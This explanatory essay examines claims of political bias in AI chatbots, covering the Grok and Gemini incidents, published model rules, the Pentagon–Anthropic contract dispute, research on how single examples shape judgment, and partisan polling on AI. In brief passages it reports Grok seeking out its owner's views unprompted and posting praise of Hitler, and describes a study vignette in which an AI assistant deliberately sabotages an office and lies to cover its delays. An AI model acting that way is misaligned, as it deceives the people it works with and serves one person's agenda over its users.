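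Grok's answers only partly matched what its owner, Elon Musk, wanted. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times's finding that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved left. Grok has also deferred to Musk when its written instructions didn't ask it to. Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering a question about US immigration policy, although The Decoder found nothing in its system prompt that told it to consider them.

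### Applying one standard to Google and xAI

| | Gemini's images, February 2024 | Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone told the system to do | Show a range of people | Give a specific response on a political topic | Offend the "politically correct" if need be, and match the tone of the post |
| The company's account of that instruction | Intended, but badly designed | Unauthorised | Out of date, and restored by mistake |
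| Did anyone want these outputs? | Almost certainly not | Yes, at least one person | Almost certainly not |
| What leaders had said publicly about the aim | The feature should work for users everywhere | Musk had promoted the same claim | Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke" |

Google and xAI explain their worst outputs in much the same way. Each had written an instruction that reflected somebody's values, and each says the results went far beyond what it wanted. A critic who accepts this explanation from Google for the images of Nazi soldiers should accept it from xAI for the praise of Hitler, unless other evidence separates the two cases. On the broader question of whether the owner set out to change the product's politics, Musk's statements are better evidence than anything public about Google.

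Critics on the left have not always separated these questions. 404 Media wrote under its headline about the May replies that "large language models are reflections of the people who program them." If that were true of Gemini, Google's staff would have believed that Hitler's army included many Black soldiers. Molloy's claim that Musk was "caught" fits the prompt changes and the birth-rate answer well but the Hitler posts poorly.

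Officials on the right who treated Gemini's errors as the product of an ideology have been more forgiving of Grok. In January 2026, six months after "MechaHitler", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. He declared that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, announced that Grok would join the military's AI platform, and thanked Musk (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Hegseth may have believed that xAI had fixed the problem, but Google had also paused its image generator within weeks and apologised, and the executive order still criticised the images more than a year later.

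People can criticise Grok more harshly without applying a double standard, because praising Hitler in public is worse than drawing a Viking with the wrong skin colour. But the harm an output does doesn't show whether anyone intended it, and people who are angry about the harm tend to be more certain of the intention than they should be.

### Single lines from published rules

People share a company's written rules one line at a time, as they do screenshots, so readers may still have to guess at what the company intended, even though someone there chose the words.

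The clearest case is the line in Grok's system prompt that told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, on the condition that it had good support for them. Many readers know the line without that condition, which is how Czopek quotes it, and The Decoder shortened it further to "be politically incorrect". A nearby instruction told Grok to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" and then to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) quotes these passages at greater length. A defender of xAI could accurately quote only the half about all parties, and a critic only the half about the media.

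The missing condition matters more for judging the company's intent than for predicting what the chatbot will do. A company that asks for well-supported claims is not asking for slurs. But Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A condition that reassures a human reader may therefore have little effect on the output.

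Published rules can also be incomplete. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about offending "politically correct" people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, is missing from the company's published prompt history. His *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* relays an anonymous user's report that a more expensive version of Grok refused to show its instructions. This looked like secrecy from a company that had promised openness, though Willison later added that it might be only a display error. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer in April 2025 even though xAI had withdrawn the February instruction, which suggests that the company had other ways to steer it.

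A longer document gives readers more lines to choose from. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists, in no particular order, values for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm. A conservative could post one of them, the protection of vulnerable groups, on its own as a sign of progressive politics. A progressive could post two others, respect for legitimate authority and the benefits of innovation, as signs of conservative politics. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and, by default, to keep its political opinions to itself.

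OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, can also be quoted selectively. It tells models to avoid taking sides on most disputed moral questions, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. A critic can accuse OpenAI of moral cowardice by quoting only the general rule, or of preaching by quoting only the exception. Even people who read both can disagree about which disputes count as human rights questions, and a single line won't settle that.

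Rules like these are good evidence of how a company wants the public to see its intentions, and often of what it does intend. To find out whether the product follows them, someone has to compare them with its answers. If a company promises balance in its constitution and an audit finds a political lean, the document can't show whether the company failed to carry out its policy or never meant it.

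### The Pentagon and Anthropic's "woke" limits

In 2026 a dispute over two limits on military use reached the federal courts. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The company had deliberately put these limits in its contracts, so nobody had to infer them from odd outputs. The only question about intent was whether the company had a partisan purpose.

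The government linked the limits to ideology early on. On 9 January Hegseth set out an AI strategy in a memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes two requirements that appear side by side in the memo. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the speech at SpaceX, Hegseth also moved from "equitable AI" to models that "won't allow you to fight wars" within a few sentences.

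A complaint about a model's tuning is different from a complaint about its usage policy. Tuning affects what the model answers, while a usage policy restricts what customers may do with it. A company could sell a chatbot that argues like a committed conservative and still forbid its use in autonomous weapons, or sell a very progressive chatbot with no restrictions.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by the 27th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. On the 26th the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. Amodei refused the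 demand later that day, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", Fortune (2026) reported. On paper, neither side wanted the two uses Anthropic forbade, but they disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to forbid them.

Trump described the dispute differently, writing in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes that he would never allow "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" to dictate how the military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

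The two limits are weak evidence of left-wing politics. Many conservatives distrust government surveillance, and wanting a human to control lethal weapons is not specific to one party. Anthropic had also worked closely with the military. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the military used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. The refusal was also weak evidence for progressives who took it as proof that Anthropic was on their side.

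The government had a better argument that did not depend on the word "woke". It was that voters elect the people who direct the military, and a supplier that can veto lawful operations, or alter its product during one, is a risk whatever its politics. The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 came months later and were unrelated to the military, but they made the worry about altered products more credible.

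The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. *Judge rejects Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic* (2026) reports that she noted in her order that Trump and Hegseth had called the company "woke" and its people "left-wing nut jobs". On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to Fortune (2026).

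The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about the other law. It voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one.

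Lin's ruling was about punishment for speech, and the appeals court's was about the risk of relying on a supplier. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude's answers lean left, so the rulings don't support using the dispute as evidence of a left lean.

### From employees' politics to the product's

Vance's main argument in Alabama was that AI products will be progressive because the people who build them are. There is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders are progressive. Amodei urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and called Trump a "feudal warlord", and the company hired several former Biden officials. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek more generally that chatbots reflect their creators. Most audits do find a left lean, as one would expect if Vance were right.

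Political donations, a popular measure of a company's politics, cover only the employees who give, most of whom have no part in deciding how a chatbot answers. Donations can also suggest the opposite lean from the one a company's models show. Campaign filings show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fund in 2025, yet OpenAI's models have shown the strongest left lean in several of the best tests.

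Chatbots from openly conservative companies provide a better check, because they should all lean right if a maker's outlook passes into its product by itself. Brookings gave political quizzes to two of them. Arya, from the social network Gab, scored as far right as one quiz could measure, and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. Brookings attributes this to successful tuning. Truth Search, from Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored on the left in both quizzes, probably because it runs on technology from another company, Perplexity, and shows little sign of retraining. Together with Grok, these cases suggest that owners who want a right-leaning chatbot have to work to get one, and that a chatbot's leaning left doesn't prove anyone tried to make it do so.

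The main objection to inferring a plan from employees' politics is that people who share an outlook can shape a product without planning to. In an invented example, a new chatbot has 100 faults that slant left and 100 that slant right, and its testers are mostly progressive. They catch 90 of the right-slanted faults, which annoy them, and 60 of the left-slanted ones, which are easier for them to miss. The company fixes everything they report and releases a chatbot with 40 left-slanted faults and 10 right-slanted ones. Users will find four left-slanted faults for each right-slanted one, even though every tester did the job honestly.

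Something like this may have happened with Gemini. The public found the historical errors and the refusals within three weeks, with requests anyone could think of. Either Google's testers never tried those requests, or they saw the results and weren't alarmed enough to stop the launch. A group with more varied politics might have tried "a white family" on the first day, though it might also have been just as rushed.

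This objection disputes the conspiracy in Vance's argument, but much of his complaint still holds. A slanted answer is just as bad for the user if nobody planned it, and a company that hires its testers and raters from one part of the political spectrum is responsible for what they miss. Outsiders could look for such a blind spot by reporting similar faults from both political directions and timing the repairs. Similar delays would count against a bias in what the company notices. If the company regularly took weeks longer to act on complaints from one side, it would have a problem to fix, whether or not anyone there had intended it.

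## Why one example persuades, and why partisans read it differently

Most people who see a viral example don't know how many attempts it took, what the system prompt contained or what an audit would find. Decades of psychology experiments suggest that many people would give this information too little weight even if they had it. Most of these experiments used news stories, student essays or government offices, so applying their findings to screenshots of an AI system's political answers is partly guesswork.

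### Vivid cases and stated rates

Communication researchers call a case that illustrates a wider issue an *exemplar*. In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Gibson and Zillmann gave people a magazine-style article about carjacking. Some readers were told that about 75% of victims suffered trivial injuries, 20% minor ones and 4% crippling ones, and that fewer than 1% died. Others got only rough comparisons of how common these outcomes were. The article also described two carjackings in vivid detail, and their outcome varied by version, from no real harm to the victims' deaths.

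According to *News Effects*, an encyclopedia article on this research, people who read about the most violent carjackings grossly overestimated how many carjackings kill or cripple someone, even when the article they read included the correct percentages. The error was larger among people who answered a week later. The usual explanation is that a vivid case comes to mind more easily than a number and so has too much influence on the estimate.

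A company that answers a screenshot with a statistic has the same problem as the carjacking article. OpenAI's estimate of how rarely ChatGPT shows political bias is abstract, while ChatGPT's poem about Biden and its refusal to write one about Trump are easy to remember and retell. If the carjacking result applies here, the estimate would do little to correct the impression those examples leave, and even less a week later.

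Warning people that a case is unusual may not help. In a 1980 experiment by Hamill and colleagues, a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system made people view welfare less positively. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, reports that this happened whether the researchers had described the person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients.

Screenshots have another advantage over statistics because they show the chatbot's exact words. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, cite earlier research in which personal testimony influenced people more when quoted directly than when paraphrased. In their own experiment, white Americans read news stories about immigration, some of which identified a particular victim. Identifying the victim made readers more supportive of policies that would help if the victim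 closely resembled them, but less supportive if the victim was unlike them. Someone with a camera over the front door may therefore sympathise with Vance's homeowner, while the X user who mocked Keeper was unlikely to be moved by its founder's complaint.

The theoretical paper *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues that people lack the "metacognitive ability" to allow for how their samples were selected. If so, a reader may know that nobody posts an AI system's dull answers and still fail to take them into account.

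The size of the effect is less certain than the best-known experiments suggest. Across many studies, examples most clearly affect people's estimates of how common something is. Even that result becomes weaker when the analysis accounts for many of the measurements coming from the same studies.

### From behaviour to character

*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a tendency to infer someone's lasting traits from behaviour that the situation can fully explain. In the classic demonstration, Jones and Harris (1967) showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen the side, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. An assigned essay reveals nothing about the writer's opinion, but students still inferred that the writer agreed with it to some extent, though much less than when told the writer had a choice.

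A user's prompt can assign a chatbot a side to argue, as the debate coach did in Jones and Harris's study. If someone tells a chatbot to argue for gun control and crops the instruction out of the screenshot, other people see only a one-sided essay. Restoring the instruction would probably weaken their impression of the chatbot's politics without removing it, since Jones and Harris's readers still inferred the writer's views when they knew the coach had assigned the side.

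Gilbert and Malone give four causes of the bias that could each affect how people read a viral example. People may not know what is influencing the behaviour, for example because a screenshot omits the system prompt. They may know about an influence but underestimate it. For example, few people would guess that limiting Claude to 30 words could more than double its share of one-sided answers. They may see the behaviour as more extreme than it is, so that a mild preference looks like propaganda. Or they may infer a trait immediately and then adjust too little for the circumstances.

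All this research is about people judging other people. But a chatbot writes fluently, often calls itself "I" and apologises for its mistakes, which makes it easy to judge the same way. A reader could easily take ChatGPT's poem about Biden as a sincere opinion, even though the user had asked for praise. People can then extend the judgment to the company, as if the model were an employee repeating its employer's views.

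### From one machine to all of them

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied what people conclude about other algorithms when one fails. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, and preregistered each one by publishing its plan in advance.

In one study, 205 people read an article based on a real case in Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week when the state recalculated her needs and cut her care to 32 hours without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and others that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, with the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

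Longoni and colleagues call this wider generalisation *algorithmic transference*. They found gaps of about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology, so ignorance about technology doesn't fully explain them. People expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person, but because nobody in these studies read about an algorithm that worked properly, the ratings don't show how much the story changed those expectations.

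The researchers attribute the gap in expected errors to people's belief that algorithms are much alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people who do it at 4.46. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap. To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants in another study that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Putting a human in charge of the final decision also removed the gap.

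The study of 502 people also included a question related to the correspondence bias. Participants attributed the algorithm's decision to internal causes more than the person's decision (averages of 4.17 and 5.10, where lower numbers mean more internal). This difference did not explain why they expected other algorithms to fail. It was also not clearly a mistake, because the story mentioned no outside pressure that might have excused the algorithm.

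The assumption that chatbots are all alike is partly correct. Two people using the same version of Claude are using the same model, so a strange answer in one conversation is better evidence about the next conversation than one clerk's error is about another clerk's work. The assumption is weaker across companies, because their models differ in how far they lean. But most of them lean left, so someone who carelessly generalises from a left-slanted ChatGPT answer to "AI" will often be right about the direction.

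People may generalise less from an AI's failure if they blame the company. In a further study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues compared a failure by an algorithm, a person and a brand. Participants rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They attributed the brand's failure mainly to human decisions. A listener who thinks Claude removed the intruder's description by itself might therefore expect ChatGPT to do the same, while one who thinks Anthropic ordered the removal might see only a problem with Anthropic. Vance wanted his audience to believe the slant was both deliberate and industry-wide. His claim that nearly all of AI's builders share the same politics would explain how it could be both.

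That application goes beyond the evidence. Longoni and colleagues studied errors with a clear right answer, so their results don't show whether people generalise in the same way when it is debatable whether there was an error, as it usually is with political slant.

### The AI double standard

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human office assistant. In the immoral version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which got many colleagues into trouble. In the neutral version, it followed the normal procedure for installing software. Participants then rated how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure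 had told them not to.

The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. This time participants rated both AIs and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means people expected worse behaviour.

| Group that participants rated | After the neutral act | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
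| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether it was a chatbot or a human, and the difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the bad AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but the bad human had no clear effect on their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. People who had read about the bad AI also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern.

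The result reflects less badly on AI than the name suggests. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected better behaviour from AIs than from humans. They also had good reason to learn less from Ezal the human. Everyone has known many people, some of them dishonest, so one more dishonest assistant adds little to what they know. Far fewer people have encountered an AI that sabotaged an office, and it is sensible to learn more from a single case when you have less experience to compare it with.

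Manoli and colleagues suggest that this lack of experience and a tendency to see AIs as all alike may help explain the result, but they tested neither explanation. Between the experiments, they also named the assistant, widened the groups and asked everyone about both, and any of these changes might explain why the effect on humans disappeared.

### The hostile media effect

Nearly everyone agrees that sabotaging an office is wrong, but with political examples people disagree about whether the behaviour was bad, and sometimes about what the behaviour was. In the *hostile media effect*, partisans on opposing sides each see the same coverage as biased against their own side.

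Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, studied reactions to news about a massacre in Beirut in September 1982. Militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city, and much of the coverage concerned Israel's share of the blame. The researchers showed 36 minutes of American network news to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral views. The two scales in the table run from 1 (most anti-Israeli) to 9 (most pro-Israeli).

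| Question | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the programmes biased? (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| What were the editors' own views? | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

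Vallone and colleagues offer two explanations. Partisans think that most of the reliable evidence supports their side, so a report that gives both sides equal weight seems unfair to them. Partisans on opposite sides also notice or remember different things, which would explain why the students disagreed so widely about the share of favourable references on the same tape. Both explanations could apply to Maya and Tom, the neighbours who disagreed about the answer on gas stoves. Tom might think that four arguments for a ban and one against it misrepresent the evidence, and he might also remember the four better than the one.

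The last row of the table is especially relevant to AI companies. The pro-Arab students judged the editors to be pro-Israeli, while the pro-Israeli students placed them slightly on the other side, though neither group had direct evidence about the editors. People make a similar inference when they call a chatbot's answer proof of its maker's politics.

The experiment does not show that the coverage was balanced. The neutral students also thought it leaned against Israel, and their answers were much closer to the pro-Israeli students' than to the pro-Arab students'. One side can be right about the direction of a bias and still exaggerate its size. In both partisan groups, the students who rated their own knowledge of the events more highly saw more bias.

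The effect seems to require strong feelings. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers surveyed 160 voters about coverage of the 1980 presidential election. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed specific articles to Carter and Reagan supporters, few of whom still felt strongly, and the effect did not appear. If chatbots follow the same pattern, people who search for and post viral examples will be more prone to the effect than the average user.

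Few researchers have tested the hostile media effect with AI. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite* (2025), people read a news story by either a human journalist or a news bot. The further an outlet's politics were from a reader's own, the less credible the reader found both the outlet and the story. Readers trusted the human more but thought the bot was less biased. People may therefore expect a machine to be more neutral, which could make a slanted answer more shocking, though the experiment did not test that. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) applied the idea to chatbots in China, with a foreign or a domestic AI correcting misinformation about climate change. Because it compared AIs by country, it is only loosely related to American arguments about left and right.

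### What partisanship still explains

Democrats and Republicans both mostly saw a left slant in the chatbot answers that Westwood and colleagues showed them, as Harrison reported. This pattern better fits the relative hostile media effect, a weaker version of the original, in which both sides see the same direction of bias and the side it works against sees more of it. The original hostile media effect doesn't match, because it predicts that Democrats will see a right slant in the same answers in which Republicans see a left slant.

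Partisanship can still affect how large the slant seems and whether it seems like a fault. Democrats and Republicans may also disagree about the company's intent, as the students did about the editors' views, and they usually see different examples.

The agreement Westwood found might also be weaker outside an experiment, because his readers did not know which company had made each model. A viral example usually comes with the company's name and often an angry caption. Trump's critics judged America.gov's chatbot partly by who owned it, and a reader who saw the same text without the owner's name might have reacted less strongly.

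### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people one political answer from a chatbot and then measured what they believed about the model, its maker and AI in general. The closest studies had different aims. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had partisans discuss political topics with slanted chatbots and measured the effect on their own opinions and decisions. Govers, Pareek and colleagues (2025) had people read biased news articles and then question a biased chatbot, and measured the effect on their opinions and trust. Experiments that warn people about a chatbot's bias test the effect of being told about it, which may differ from the effect of seeing an example.

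Researchers could fill this gap without any new methods. They would start by asking a chatbot the same political question 1,000 times and counting how many answers slanted each way. They would then recruit Democrats and Republicans and randomly show each person a left-slanted answer, a right-slanted answer, a balanced answer or nothing. Everyone would then estimate:

- how many of 100 answers to that question from the same chatbot would slant left, and how many right
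- how many of its answers to other political questions would do so
- how likely it is that the company wanted the chatbot to favour one side
- how many of 100 answers from a rival company's chatbot would slant each way

Asking again a week later would show whether the impression grows, as it did in the carjacking experiment.

The researchers could measure how much one example changes people's beliefs by comparing those who saw it with the group that saw nothing. They could then use the 1,000 answers to check whether the change made people's estimates more or less accurate, if they also tested the rival chatbot and the other questions.

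A few additions would separate the explanations. The researchers could tell some participants that a screenshot showed the only one-sided answer in 1,000 attempts. If these participants gave the same estimates as those who weren't told this, they would be ignoring how the example was selected. Other participants could see ten answers in their true proportions. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* used a similar comparison, in which some readers of an article about struggling family farms saw only failing farms, while others saw failing and successful farms in proportion to their real numbers. The researchers could tell a further group that a newspaper columnist wrote the slanted text, to test whether people generalise more from a machine than from a person.

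Testing examples from both sides would show how much partisanship adds. If Republicans reacted strongly to the left-slanted answer and hardly at all to the right-slanted one, and Democrats did the reverse, partisanship would explain much of the reaction. If everyone reacted about equally to both, the vividness of a single case would be a better explanation.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Arkansas study's, researchers would need about 120 people in each group. For an effect half that size, they would need about 480 per group, or nearly 4,000 across the four basic conditions in both parties. A reliable comparison of how the two parties react would take even more people, but Westwood and colleagues recruited 10,007.

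## Trust in AI by party, and what a charge of bias does to users

Nobody has measured how one viral example affects people's trust in AI. But pollsters have often asked supporters of both American parties about AI, and a few researchers have told users that a chatbot is biased and recorded the effects. The poll questions cover at least five different opinions: liking AI, trusting its answers, thinking it politically biased, trusting the companies that make it, and trusting the government to regulate it. Commentators tend to group all of these together as "trust in AI".

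One person can hold these opinions in almost any combination. A nurse might like AI because it drafts her notes, distrust what it tells her about a Senate race, not know which way it leans, dislike the companies, and expect nothing from Congress. If a pollster asks her only about the companies and her answer is reported in a headline as distrust of AI, readers will misunderstand most of her views.

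### What each party thinks of AI

Three polls from 2026 cover four of the five opinions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) had 2,585 respondents and ran from 1 to 4 June. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February and published in June.

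| Opinion | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 36% | 41% |
| Trusts AI for accurate, unbiased information on politics and current events | The Center Square | 39% | 34% |
| Chatbots are politically biased | No recent national figure | – | – |
| Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 53% | 65% |
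| Not confident that the US government will regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues | 61% | 74% |

The parties differ little on whether AI will harm the country and whether people can trust its answers. With groups of this size, chance could produce most of a five-point gap. The gaps on companies and government are more than twice as large, and both are new. In 2024 the parties hardly differed about the companies, and it was Republicans who had less confidence in the government.

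How much people seem to like AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a survey from 1 to 5 October, 54% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 39% unfavourably. In the Annenberg survey, only 22% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. Another 34% expected equal good and bad effects, an answer not available when the only choices are favourable and unfavourable.

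The parties differ more on questions about danger. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But people in both parties worry about the speed of development, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports an October poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was moving too fast.

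The Center Square asked the question closest to the subject of viral examples, which was whether voters trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. 57% answered "not very much" or "not at all". According to the article, 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trusted AI "a great deal", but these figures probably combine the top two answers, because otherwise almost nobody would have chosen the answer between "a great deal" and "not very much".

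The question also combines distrust of AI for making things up with distrust of it for taking sides, so the parties could have similar totals for different reasons. A broader question about trust in AI gave similar results in February, when YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all and that Republicans were more likely to trust it than Democrats or independents.

Few people have much experience to base these answers on. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that only 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed from 12 to 18 October were using chatbots to get information about the election, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. Most of the others can judge a chatbot's election answers only from what they hear.

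### Companies, governments and parties

Republicans and Democrats have diverged over OpenAI in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known brands by reputation. According to Axios, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Anthropic, which joined the ranking in 2026, had a one-point gap between the parties. It ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

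Questions about the leaders of AI companies measure something different. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders. But in the Navigator survey, 65% of people were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Many of Quinnipiac's respondents must therefore have been judging a type of person, or better-known executives such as Musk. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked in November, has the same problem. Semafor reported that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" could mean a bank or an employer as easily as OpenAI.

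Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the government to regulate AI. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026 among Democrats, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The question's wording again matters. The Washington Times (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had some or a lot of trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI well. Some Republicans may have lost trust between the two surveys, but some may also trust their country more than its government.

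People can have little confidence in regulators and still want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% and 9% thought it had done too much.

News reports also use "trust" for the question of which party would handle AI better, which doesn't measure which party's voters trust a chatbot. In a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September, voters preferred Republicans by 42% to 40%, which is within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described this as a Republican lead "in AI trust". A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. In October, Navigator had them ahead by 32% to 23%, with 44% trusting neither party or unsure. When so many people have no settled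 preference, a poll's result can depend on how easily they can decline to choose.

### Which way people think chatbots lean

Pollsters have rarely asked people whether chatbots are politically biased. Imagining the Digital Future (2024), a research centre at Elon University, asked Americans whether chatbots were mostly fair or mostly biased on political questions, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were not sure. Only 23% of adults had used a chatbot at the time, so the result may be out of date.

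No recent national poll seems to have asked which way ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok leans. The large study by Westwood and colleagues can't substitute for such a poll because its participants rated answers from unnamed models, as Polarization Research Lab explains. A poll about named chatbots would measure their reputations, which a viral example might change.

The best substitute comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which asked 2,144 Americans to place ChatGPT on a five-point scale from strong left-wing bias to strong right-wing bias. Among those who had not been warned about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but most people had no strong opinion. The participants were paid volunteers from the survey site Prolific. They rated ChatGPT just after it had tried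 to change their minds about economics over three rounds of conversation, which could have affected their ratings.

### Why Republicans are warmer towards AI

Republicans view AI more favourably than Democrats do, even though Republican leaders have spent much of the past two years calling it "woke". There is much weaker evidence that Republicans grew warmer towards AI during 2026, as commentators often claim. In the Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Neither figure shows that a party became warmer overall, because that also depends on how many people's opinions got worse.

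Polls that repeated a question show little lasting change. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI fell from 55% in December 2025 to 47% in September 2026, then rose to 54% in October. Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same question in February and March as in the summer. The share of Republicans who expected a negative impact fell from 38% to 36%, which could easily be chance. Republicans view AI more favourably than Democrats do, and the parties have moved apart on companies and government since 2024, but at least part of that change came from Democrats becoming more hostile.

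The most popular explanation is that Republicans follow Trump, who has promoted the industry while attacking "woke AI". In a 2026 Fox News poll, 57% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, compared with 53% of all Republicans. Republican opinion also recovered in Navigator's October survey, weeks after Trump held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". But the September low had coincided with public warnings from AI leaders about the technology's dangers, so opinion may have recovered only because the scare had passed. Chance may also explain some of the movement, because a typical national survey includes only a few hundred Republicans.

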